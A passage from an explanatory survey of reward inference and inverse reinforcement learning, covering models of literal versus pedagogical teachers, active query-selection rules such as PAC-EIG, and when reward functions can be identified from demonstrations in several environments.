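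Now let each model infer the goals, starting from even odds. Under both, x always means A and z always means B, so only the three y's matter. Model 1 gives A and B equal probability after a y. Model 2 gives B a probability of 2/3, and B was indeed the goal in two of the three cases. The probability of getting all three right is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125 for model 1 and 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148 for model 2. (The paper prints one factor of 2/3 too many in the second product, but its conclusion holds.)

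Model 2 does better here because two errors cancel. One is that the learner starts from even odds, although goal B produced six of the nine demonstrations. If it starts with 2/3 for B, model 1 scores 0.148 and model 2 drops to 0.128. The example shows that correcting one wrong assumption can make the result worse while another remains, not that accurate models of teachers are useless.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad, and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and used it as the teacher. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Its error kept falling as the researchers moved its model of the teacher step by step from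 near-perfect play towards the imitation.

### What a pragmatic learner can still offer

Lazarski and Fisac answer Milli and Dragan directly. They argue that a pragmatic learner responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model is accurate, and so gives the person more control over the outcome.

Their Tetris example lets us compare this benefit with the risk of misreading a literal teacher. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, the person first. There are two possible target shapes. The first needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. Suppose people want the first shape 25% of the time, and the robot initially gives it that probability.

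The literal robot always completes the second shape because its initial belief in the first is below 1/3. It earns 2 points three times in four and nothing otherwise, so it averages 1.5 with either kind of teacher. The pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean the first shape, so it always earns 2 with a pedagogical teacher. But a literal teacher who wants the second shape may also start at the side. The pragmatic robot then builds the first shape by mistake, which lowers its average with literal teachers to 1.25.

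These numbers are consistent with Milli and Dragan's ranking, but they make the pragmatic robot the better choice once more than a third of teachers are pedagogical. In the grass example, the threshold was 78 percent. Lazarski and Fisac did not test their pragmatic robot with literal teachers, so their simulations show how much it gains when teachers are pedagogical but not how much it loses when they are literal.

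A literal learner may also lose little by ignoring a teacher's efforts. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) simulates a game in which a speaker names the colour or shape of one picture among five. When the speaker chose words to suit a literal listener, a literal listener picked the right picture 85.5 percent of the time and a pragmatic one 85.6 percent. When the speaker relied on the listener to infer unstated meaning, the literal listener was right 80.5 percent of the time and the pragmatic one 81.2 percent. The speaker's choice of words mattered more than how the listener interpreted them. Every speaker in the study was trying to inform someone, so the study has no counterpart to the literal teacher in the park.

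### Learning how the teacher teaches

The learner doesn't have to commit to one assumption about how the teacher teaches. In *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) gave a robot one belief covering both the goal and the teaching strategy. Their robot sorts screws into short and long but isn't told where the boundary lies. The teacher points to one short screw at a time. Some teachers pick a short screw at random, and others pick one close to the boundary, which is more informative.

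With 100,000 simulated teachers, half of each kind, the robot that learned the teacher's strategy along with the boundary made fewer errors than robots that always assumed one strategy. In another test, 90 percent of the teachers were informative, but the robot initially assumed the two kinds were equally common. Over time it still did better than a robot that assumed every teacher was informative.

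The same approach works in the park. If the learner thinks the teacher is equally likely to be literal or pedagogical, seeing the teacher walk on the pavement lowers its probability that walking on the grass is allowed to 0.2. An answer is then worth 2 points, so the learner asks. It stops asking only when it is more than 78 percent sure that the teacher is pedagogical, the same threshold as before. If it later sees the same person walk on the grass, it can conclude that the teacher is literal and that the grass is allowed, because no other combination fits both walks.

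A robot can identify its teacher's strategy only if that strategy is on its list. Losey and O'Malley's simulated teachers each used one of the two strategies the robot knew about, whereas Milli and Dragan's participants apparently behaved in ways that neither model covers. Without a list, a learner can't rely on behaviour alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both a demonstrator's goal and how they turn goals into actions. For example, someone who never steps on the grass may be obeying a rule or may just dislike wet shoes. *Supervised Reward Inference* therefore learns the link between goals and behaviour from data instead of assuming it.

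### How much other errors about the teacher matter

A learner can misjudge its teacher in ways other than mistaking a literal teacher for a pedagogical one. In simulations with several kinds of irrational teacher, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming the teacher was a noisy expert did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one case, a short-sighted teacher walks to a small reward nearby because it can't see a larger one farther off. A learner that knows the teacher is short-sighted can allow for this, but one that assumes a noisy expert concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one.

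Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, a teacher can differ from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the learner to a very wrong goal. Their proof changes the teacher's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also prove a more reassuring result, which assumes, roughly, that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it never becomes more attractive again as the reward rises further. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the KL divergence between the teacher's actual behaviour and the learner's model of it.

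Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They prove that the standard models of behaviour are not robust to a wrong assumption about how much the teacher discounts the future, while Hong and colleagues derive a bound for the same error. Much of the disagreement arises because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward function. Without that assumption, several reward functions can produce the same behaviour at the discount rate the learner assumes but different behaviour at the real one, so goal ambiguity that seemed harmless leads to a mistake.

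Two papers from late 2026 help separate mild errors from serious ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the learner is wrong only about the teacher's β, it recovers the true reward function multiplied by a constant. The resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so small errors do little harm. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* simulates a demonstrator that is still learning which option gives the highest reward. When the observer was wrong about the demonstrator's initial beliefs, its errors generally shrank with more observations, but when it was wrong about the rule the demonstrator uses to choose, an error remained. Mistaking a literal teacher for a pedagogical one is an error about this rule, and it can make the learner's belief swing as it did in the park example.

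### One designer or several

If one designer builds both agents, most of Milli and Dragan's objection no longer applies. The designer can give the teacher exactly the policy the learner expects, which makes them the top-ranked pairing. But the two policies have to fit together, and using the same design for both agents doesn't guarantee that.

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language-model agents in a game with no hidden goals. In each of 15 rounds, both agents pick A or B, and they score 5 points if their choices differ. An agent of depth 0 ignores its partner's reasoning, one of depth 1 assumes its partner has depth 0, and so on. When each agent could see only its partner's last move, pairs whose depths differed by one scored the full 75 points. Two agents of depth 1 scored 0 because each kept its choice,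 expecting the other to switch.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's depth from past moves. It scored at least 70 with every fixed partner, but two copies of it scored 0 together when each always acted on its best estimate. A version that sampled from its estimates in proportion to their weights scored 68 with a copy of itself.

The objection applies again when agents come from different developers, since neither developer controls what the other's agent assumes. It could also apply when one developer updates the teacher but not the learner. Mu and colleagues' language-model agents all ran on the same underlying model, so their results show the effect of mismatched reasoning, not of different developers as such. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that a language-model agent may model its peers differently from one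 interaction to the next. If so, even a correct estimate of how a partner reasons could soon be out of date.

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models change how they treat a partner once they have evidence about it. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 built block structures from the scripted instructions of two speakers. Both speakers sometimes left out a colour or a number. With "Pragmatic Pia", the missing detail always matched the previous structure. With "Literal Lisa", it did so in only 4 of 12 cases. (Lisa isn't a literal teacher in the sense used so far. What she says is true, but what she leaves out means nothing.)

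A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. Always assuming a match would earn 10 points per incomplete instruction with Pia and lose 3.3 on average with Lisa, while asking would earn 5 with either. The best policy is to always ask Lisa and never ask Pia.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
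| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the three models came close to this policy. In a separate run where they rated their confidence instead of asking questions, all three gave lower ratings with Lisa, though Claude's were only barely lower. GPT-5.1, the model that asked Lisa no questions, showed the largest drop. People did adjust to the speaker. Those who asked at least one question asked on 37.1 percent of trials with the literal speaker and 27.5 percent with the pragmatic one, even though nobody answered them.

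## Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

A learner that asks its teacher for a demonstration also has to decide where the demonstration should start. In the corridor, the learner can tell which box the teacher wants from a demonstration that starts at the fork, but not from one that ends before it. Active inverse reinforcement learning (active IRL) studies how a learner should make this choice.

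Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 36 squares. The teacher is a program, called the expert, that can move in four directions or stay put. Ordinary path squares give a reward of −1, and a goal square gives +100 and ends the walk. Other squares contain mud, water or lava. The learner knows where these are but not how bad they are, so for each type it starts by treating every value between −100 and 0 as equally likely. The bottom left corner is a "jail" that an agent can enter but never leave, and its reward is negative.

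The learner repeats four steps:

1. It scores every square as a possible starting point, using its current belief.
2. It asks for a demonstration from the square with the highest score.
3. The expert demonstrates from there, following the noisy-expert formula with a β that the learner knows.
4. The learner updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

The methods differ mainly in how they calculate the score. (In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses how the environment behaves instead of where the demonstration starts.)

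### Information gain, in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. If the candidate goals have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy of the learner's beliefs about the goal is 0 bits when the learner is certain, 1 bit for two equally likely goals and 1.585 bits for three. The information gain of a query is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

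Suppose the learner knows that one of mud, water and lava is much worse than the other two, and considers the three possibilities equally likely. From some squares, the expert would take the same route in all three cases. A demonstration from one of those squares wouldn't change the learner's beliefs, so it gives 0 bits of information.

From another square, an error-free expert would go left if lava is the worst and right otherwise. One time in three, the learner sees the expert go left and becomes certain of the goal, so the entropy is 0 bits. Two times in three, it sees the expert go right, and two equally likely goals remain, so the entropy is 1 bit. The average remaining entropy is 0.667 bits, so the gain is 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

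Now suppose only two goals remain, equally likely, and the expert takes the route that fits its goal 90 percent of the time. Whichever route the learner sees, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the goal that route fits and 0.1 to the other. This lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, a gain of 0.531 bits. A second demonstration from the same square would add only about 0.21 bits, because it would often repeat what the learner had already concluded.

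Noise also changes which squares are worth asking about. In Cakmak and Lopes's battery task, the teacher made no mistakes, and the most useful demonstrations came from squares where the choice was close. But a noisy expert chooses almost at random when the options are very close. With two routes and β = 4, one route has to be better by about 0.55 points for the expert to choose it 90 percent of the time.

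A whole demonstration contains many choices, so the learner estimates its information gain by simulation. It draws a reward function r from its belief, simulates a demonstration τ that starts at square s₀, and averages the following quantity over many draws:

log₂ p(τ | r, s₀) − log₂ p(τ | s₀).

The first term uses the probability of the demonstration under the reward function that produced it, and the second uses its average probability under the learner's whole belief. In the 90 percent example, the fitting route has probability 0.9 under the true goal and 0.5 on average, so it contributes log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848. The other route contributes log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.322. Their average, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is again 0.531 bits.

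*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, compared whole demonstrations with single actions. The learner learned more from one demonstration, which averaged 8.8 steps, than from one action in a chosen square. But it learned more from the same number of separate actions, each in a square it had picked, than from one continuous demonstration. The better choice depends on what the teacher finds easier. A driver would probably rather drive for a while in a simulator than label many unrelated snapshots.

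### Five ways to score a square

Ideally, the score would be the value of information, which is how much the learner's regret would fall, on average, after a demonstration from that square. To calculate this, the learner would have to update its belief and find a new best policy for every demonstration it might see, which takes far too much computation. With each of the following rules, the learner instead uses a score that is easier to compute and plans only one query ahead.

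*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) introduced active IRL. For each square, the learner calculates how likely the expert would be to take each action under each candidate goal. It sorts these probabilities into bins and asks for a demonstration at the square where they are most spread out, which is where the expert's likely behaviour varies most between goals.

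In the simplest example, the expert walks along a line from −1 to 1 towards a point at 0.15, which the learner has to find. The learner has seen what the expert does near the two ends, and then asks for demonstrations at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. This is close to repeatedly halving the interval in which the point could lie.

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) propose a rule called ActiveVaR in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each square, the learner calculates how much reward its current policy would lose under each of many sampled goals, then takes a loss near the top of that list, such as the 95th percentile. It asks for a demonstration at the square where this near-worst loss is highest, and stops asking when the loss is below a chosen limit at every square. The limit can be a percentage, such as 5 percent of the best achievable reward.

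A 2023 rule by Kweon, Hwang and Park was the first to choose starting points for whole demonstrations. It predicts the expert's actions by averaging over the learner's belief, then adds up the entropy of the predicted action at each step of the expected demonstration.

Bajgar and colleagues propose two rules based on expected information gain (EIG). Reward-EIG scores a square by how much a demonstration starting there should reveal about the reward function. PAC-EIG scores it by how much the demonstration should reveal about whether the learner's own actions are good enough.

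The jail separates these rules clearly.

| Rule | What the score measures | Score in the jail |
|---|---|---|
| Lopes and colleagues | Disagreement among goals about the expert's action probabilities | 0 |
| ActiveVaR | Near-worst loss of the learner's current policy | 0 |
| Kweon and colleagues | Uncertainty about the expert's actions, summed | Highest on the grid |
| Reward-EIG | Information about the reward function | 0 |
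| PAC-EIG | Information about whether the learner's actions are good enough | 0 |

### Stuck in the jail

All five actions have the same result in the jail, so the expert picks each with probability 1/5, whatever the rewards for mud, water and lava are. The entropy of its next action is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the highest possible with five actions. Because the expert stays in the jail, the sum grows by 2.32 bits at every step and ends up higher than from any other starting square.

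A learner using Kweon and colleagues' rule therefore asks for a demonstration from the jail. It sees a series of random actions, which are equally likely under every candidate goal, so its belief does not change. Its scores then stay the same too, so it keeps asking for demonstrations from the jail forever.

The rule fails because it adds together two kinds of uncertainty. The entropy of the expert's next action equals the information the learner would gain about the goal by seeing that action, plus noise, which is the average entropy that remains once the learner knows the goal. In the 90 percent example, 1 bit splits into 0.531 bits of information and 0.469 bits of noise, while in the jail all 2.32 bits are noise.

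The problem can also occur without a jail. On a square where the learner knows that three actions are equally good, the expert's choice among them has an entropy of 1.585 bits. On a square where the learner doesn't know which of two actions is better, the entropy is at most 1 bit if the expert avoids the other actions. The rule of Kweon and colleagues favours the first square, although the learner can learn something only from a demonstration on the second.

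### Learning the reward and learning to act

Some researchers want to know the reward function itself, for example to understand what motivates mice in a maze, but a household robot only needs to know enough to act well. Suppose the expert can cross one lava square or go around it over five path squares. If we ignore discounting, the learner only needs to know whether lava is worse than −5, and its initial belief already makes it 95 percent sure of that. Finding out whether lava is worth −40 or −80 would greatly reduce its uncertainty about the reward but would not change its route.

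Bajgar and colleagues use a similar example to criticize Lopes and colleagues' rule. In one state, the first action is worth either 5 or 7 and the second is worth 1, so the learner already knows that the first is better. In another state, each action is worth 2 or 3, and the learner doesn't know which is better. At β = 2, they calculate a score of 1.0 for the first state and 0.86 for the second, so the learner asks for a demonstration in the first state, where it doesn't need one.

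However, this calculation leaves out the ten bins that Bajgar and colleagues use in their experiments. In the first state, the expert takes the better action with a probability above 0.999 at either value, so both probabilities fall into the same bin. The first state then scores 0, and the learner correctly asks about the second. The objection still applies when the probabilities are farther apart, such as 0.7 and 0.95.

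ActiveVaR does consider how well the learner acts, but it can ask in the wrong place. In another example from Bajgar and colleagues, one action in the first state earns 2 and the other loses 2, and both lead to a second state, where one action earns 10 and the other loses 10. The learner doesn't know which action is better in either state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst loss is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR asks about the first. (The paper gives half these losses, which leads to the same choice.) If the learner is equally likely to start in either state, its average regret is 10.5. An error-free answer lowers it to 9.5 if it is about the first state and to 1 if it is about the second.

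This matters only when the expert demonstrates a single action. A full demonstration from the first state would continue into the second state and answer both questions. Bajgar and colleagues still consider ActiveVaR a strong option.

To avoid this problem, PAC-EIG uses immediate regret, which is what the learner loses by taking its chosen action in a state and acting perfectly from then on. It compares the learner's action with each alternative and puts the result into one of three categories:

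- correct, if the alternative is no better;
- approximately correct, if the alternative is better by less than a small threshold;
- not correct, if it is better by at least the threshold.

The score is the expected information gain about these categories. The learner has to compare its action with each alternative separately, because it can know its regret exactly without knowing how to reduce it. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and one of two others is worth +50 and the other −100. The learner takes the safe action, since a guess would be worth −25 on average. It knows its regret is exactly 50, so it would have no reason to ask under a rule that measured information about total regret. Under PAC-EIG it does ask, because it doesn't know which alternative is better.

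### A guarantee for a noisy teacher

The "PAC" in PAC-EIG stands for "probably approximately correct". A policy π meets this standard if

P(R_π ≥ ε) ≤ δ,

where R_π is its regret and the probability comes from the learner's belief after the demonstrations. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the learner is at least 90 percent sure that it loses less than 0.1 points compared with the best policy.

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG reaches this standard after a finite expected number of queries. Earlier guarantees for active IRL assumed an error-free expert, which makes learning much easier because seeing the expert act once in each state is enough to find the best policy. The new proof allows for errors by the expert. It has three steps, in which |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and γ the discount factor.

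1. If no policy meets the standard, there is at least one state where the learner's action has a probability of at least δ/|S| of being worse than the best action by (1 − γ)ε or more. If the losses were smaller than that in every state, they could not add up to ε.
2. While it is still asking, the learner uses the action most likely to be best in each state, which has a probability of at least 1/|A| of being best. So in the state from step 1, the action could be either right or clearly wrong. The expert would behave differently in the two cases, so watching it there gives an expected information gain of at least

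   δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|).

3. The learner's initial uncertainty about the categories is finite. Each query removes at least the amount in step 2 on average, so the expected number of queries is at most the initial uncertainty divided by that amount.

The minimum gain falls to zero as β does.

The bound is far too loose for planning. For a grid of 100 states with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 9 trillion queries. In an experiment with these settings, a variant of PAC-EIG met the standard within 50 queries. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight. Its main use is to show that PAC-EIG can't get stuck the way the rule of Kweon and colleagues does, and that the number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

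The guarantee also requires the expert to follow the noisy-expert formula with a β the learner knows, and the learner to know exactly how actions change the state. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, and the true reward must be among those the learner considers possible.

The last assumption is important because the learner calculates the probability in the guarantee from its own beliefs. Suppose the expert values lava at +20, but the learner considers only values from −100 to 0. Demonstrations in which the expert goes out of its way to cross lava then push the learner's belief towards 0. The learner can become very sure that its policy is nearly optimal even though it misses a reward it never considered. Overestimating β has a similar effect, as it did with the two boxes.

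### What happened on the grids

Bajgar and colleagues ran each experiment with 16 random set-ups and up to 150 queries. The expert was always a program that followed the assumed formula and used the same β the learner had been given, so the experiments don't test how well the rules work when the learner's model of the teacher is wrong.

On the grid with the jail, an agent using Kweon and colleagues' rule asked for a demonstration at the jail every time and learned nothing useful. With either Reward-EIG or PAC-EIG, the agent reached an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs.

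The next grid had 100 squares, each with its own random reward, and the learner would later start from one of only two squares. Each query asked for a single action. The best rule was a version of PAC-EIG that multiplies the regret in each state by how often the learner expects to be there. Its regret had fallen to zero by query 50. Ordinary PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, so most of the advantage came from ignoring parts of the grid that the learner would rarely visit.

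On a grid of 64 squares where the learner could start anywhere, the choice of objective no longer made much difference. Reward-EIG and the regret-based rules did about equally well, both at learning the reward and at acting. ActiveVaR roughly matched them, while the other earlier rules did worse. Kweon and colleagues' rule stopped improving much after about 50 queries because it kept querying squares where several actions were about equally good.

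How much a learner gains by choosing its queries depends on whether it can use one answer to learn about other states. On a grid where only the goal's location was unknown, Lopes and colleagues found that a learner that chose its queries needed about a third as many answers as one that asked at random. When every square had its own unrelated reward, they found no apparent advantage. The mud, water and lava grid, with its three unknown values, is a favourable case because the learner can use one detour around lava to learn about every lava square.

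Brown and colleagues also tested queries in which the robot demonstrates and the teacher marks the good and bad parts. The robot learned more per query with a rule based on information gain than with ActiveVaR, but the rule took 866 seconds to choose each query, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds. Later methods have reduced this difference. In the 2025 experiments, scoring the squares took almost no time, but updating the belief took 5 seconds to 5 minutes per query.

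To speed up that step, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action and how uncertain that value is. The reward is then the value of an action minus the discounted value of the best next action, so the whole task doesn't have to be solved again for every candidate reward. The paper applies the method to tasks that include Lunar Lander, highway driving and two Atari games, so active IRL is no longer limited to small grids.

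### A robot that names what it is unsure of

A program can demonstrate from any square without knowing why the learner chose it, but a person may do better if the learner explains its choice. In Merker and colleagues' work, a robot that carries coffee past a laptop names the feature it is unsure of before it asks for more demonstrations. The robot fills in a fixed sentence, whereas a language-model agent would compose its own questions.

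To find that feature, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. The cup's tilt hardly varies if the person keeps it upright, while the distance to the laptop varies widely if they pay no attention to it. Features differ in how much variation counts as wide, so Merker and colleagues first simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible combination of features. They recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrators attended to it and when they didn't. The robot compares the real demonstrations with these records and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features. Irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, also vary widely, so a language model filters them out beforehand.

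After the new demonstrations, the robot interprets the two sets differently. For the original set, it uses a low β for the feature it named and a high β for the others. For the new set, it does the reverse, because it has just directed the person's attention to that feature. If the person now keeps well away from the laptop, the robot concludes that the distance matters. If the distance still varies, it concludes that the person doesn't care about it.

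In simulation, a program gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four relevant features, then up to five more on request. When one feature was neglected, targeted requests led to better rewards than random ones, whichever feature it was. But when the program neglected the cup's height above the table, the learned reward was good from the start, because the demonstrations happened to do well on height.

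Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. They all knew the four objectives, which were to keep the mug upright, keep it near the table's surface, keep the arm away from the laptop, and keep the arm away from people. Each person taught under three conditions, in varying order, and gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in each condition. The robot was unsure about the distance to people in one task and about the distance to the laptop in the other. In the table, a reward change of 1 equals the difference between the best and worst test paths.

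| Before the demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload score | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| The robot showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| The robot named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

Only the explanation led to an improvement on average, and its advantage over the other two conditions was statistically significant. The improvement was small, about 2 percent of the scale. Workload and preference did not differ significantly. Some participants liked seeing the robot's current path because it gave them something concrete to correct, but in that condition people often misidentified the feature the robot was unsure about.

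Much of the benefit came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues weighted all demonstrations equally, the change after an explanation was −0.017, about as bad as in the other conditions. When they used the special weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. But the robot would have had no good reason to use that weighting in the other two conditions, because it could not know which feature the person was attending to.

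The explanation did change how people demonstrated. They reported concentrating on the feature the robot had named, and the other features varied more than in the other conditions. A robot that assumed people had been equally careful about every feature in these new demonstrations could therefore learn the laptop distance but become less sure about the tilt of the cup. The learner in the park faced a harder version of this problem, because it had to guess whether the teacher was trying to inform it. This robot has more reason to assume that the teacher is, because it asked for the demonstration.

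The study doesn't show how well the whole system works with people, because the robot always named the right feature and every participant had been told that the feature mattered. A robot in a home might name the wrong feature, or one its owner doesn't care about. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters, and request demonstrations only if the owner says yes.

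## Changing the environment to separate goals that fit the same demonstrations

Some goals lead to the same behaviour in every state of an environment, so choosing where a demonstration starts can't separate them. The learner has to see the teacher act in an environment that works differently.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that matters. Rescaling all rewards, or adding the same constant to each, only changes the units of the goal. With an error-free teacher, no experiment can rule out a reward that is constant everywhere. The ambiguity that matters arises when the environment gives the teacher no chance to show which goal it has. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another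 square, y. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4, the agent goes to y. This shows that y is worth something, and roughly how much compared with x.

### Two rewards, one behaviour

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by taking action a to

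R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path, the potential the teacher gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on leaving. This leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which the teacher can't change.

Suppose a teacher moves between rooms A and B by pressing buttons. The green button keeps it where it is and the red one takes it to the other room. The discount factor γ is 0.5. Under reward 1, pressing green in room B earns 1 point and every other press earns 0. Reward 2 is reward 1 shaped with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2.

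| Room and button | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, green | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, green | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, red | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Reward 1 gives a steady bonus for being in room B, while reward 2 gives a single bonus for arriving there and a penalty for leaving. But under both rewards, red is better by 0.5 in room A and green is better by 1.5 in room B. The noisy-expert formula depends only on these differences, so the teacher presses each button as often under reward 1 as under reward 2, whatever its β.

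### What a noisy teacher reveals

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much remains open. Their teacher is entropy-regularized, which means that it maximizes its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. This produces noisy behaviour much like the noisy expert's, and the weight on the bonus, λ, corresponds to 1/β. Suppose the learner knows the teacher's policy π perfectly. Then for any choice of numbers v(s), one per state, exactly one reward function produces this policy and gives each state the value v(s):

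r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the sum is over next states s′. The demonstrations determine only the first term. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy fixes n × (k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, and the other n are free. In the two rooms, that leaves two of the four numbers open. An action's value combines what it earns now with what it leads to later, and behaviour in one environment doesn't show how to divide the total between them.

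*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited demonstrations from the noisy expert determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward, and it allows any reward for an outcome that never happens.

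An error-free teacher reveals even less, because it presses the same buttons whether room B gives 1 point per step or 100. A noisy teacher makes fewer mistakes when more points are at stake, so a learner that knows β can work out the scale of the rewards, but only if the noise follows the assumed formula exactly.

None of this matters if the learner will act in the same building, because the same buttons are best under every remaining candidate. Now suppose that in a new building the buttons in room A have the opposite effects, so that green leads to room B and red does nothing. The teacher's true goal is reward 1, but in the old building the learner inferred reward 2, under which pressing red in room A earns 1 point. It therefore presses red forever, expecting a total of 2, but earns nothing. Pressing green and then collecting a point per step in room B would have earned it 1 after discounting.

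Potential shaping on its own would not cause this mistake. Ng and colleagues proved that it preserves the best policies in every environment, as long as the bonus is for arriving in room B and not for pressing red. But in the old building, pressing red in room A always led to room B and pressing green there never did, so the demonstrations give no information about the reward for a green press that leads to room B. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state and an action has different effects in the new environment, the old demonstrations are compatible with any expected reward for that action. The learner's behavior there then depends on its built-in assumptions.

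### When two environments are enough

The learner can avoid the mistake by watching the teacher in both buildings. In room A of the new building, a teacher with reward 1 prefers green (1 versus 0.5), and a teacher with reward 2 prefers red (2 versus 0).

The second building also rules out every other rival. A reward function that fits the old building differs from the true one by shaping with some potentials Φ(A) and Φ(B). To fit the new building too, that difference must also be shaping there. Room B works the same way in both buildings, so each room's potential must be the same in both. In room A, shaping changes the reward for green by 0.5Φ(A) − Φ(A) in the old building and by 0.5Φ(B) − Φ(A) in the new one. These are equal only if Φ(A) = Φ(B), in which case shaping adds the same constant to every reward.

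Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if it leaves only this constant undetermined, and prove that observing the teacher's policy in such a pair is enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the definition into a test that a computer can run. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and I the identity matrix. The test uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action, in which I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ sit side by side. Two environments suffice if and only if the rank of this matrix, the number of independent rows, is 2|S| − 1. For the two buildings the rank is 3, as required.

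Two teachers with the same reward function can be enough to separate the goals in a single building if one is more patient than the other, because they weigh the future differently. The two rooms also pass Rolland and colleagues' test for this.

In practice, the learner has to estimate the policies and transition probabilities, and small errors can change the rank of a matrix. Cao and colleagues add that if two environments are nearly alike, the recovered reward can be unreliable even when they suffice in principle.

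Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can separate every goal that fits the demonstrations if the problem has an exogenous variable, which changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather or the stock market. A teacher who enjoys rain for its own sake and one who hates it may act identically, since neither can affect the weather. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner can't affect the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition, under which any reward that fits the demonstrations in two environments leads to the best policy in a particular third one.

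### Choosing the environments

If the learner can design environments freely, it needs surprisingly few. Amin and Singh assume an error-free teacher whose reward depends only on the state, and a learner that sees the teacher's whole policy in each environment. Their method has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the teacher either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which one it values more. Pair up the winners and repeat until the best state remains, then find the worst state in the same way.
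2. In every other state, let the teacher either stay or take a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds, halving the range each time, until the teacher is almost indifferent. The odds then give the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1.

One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough.

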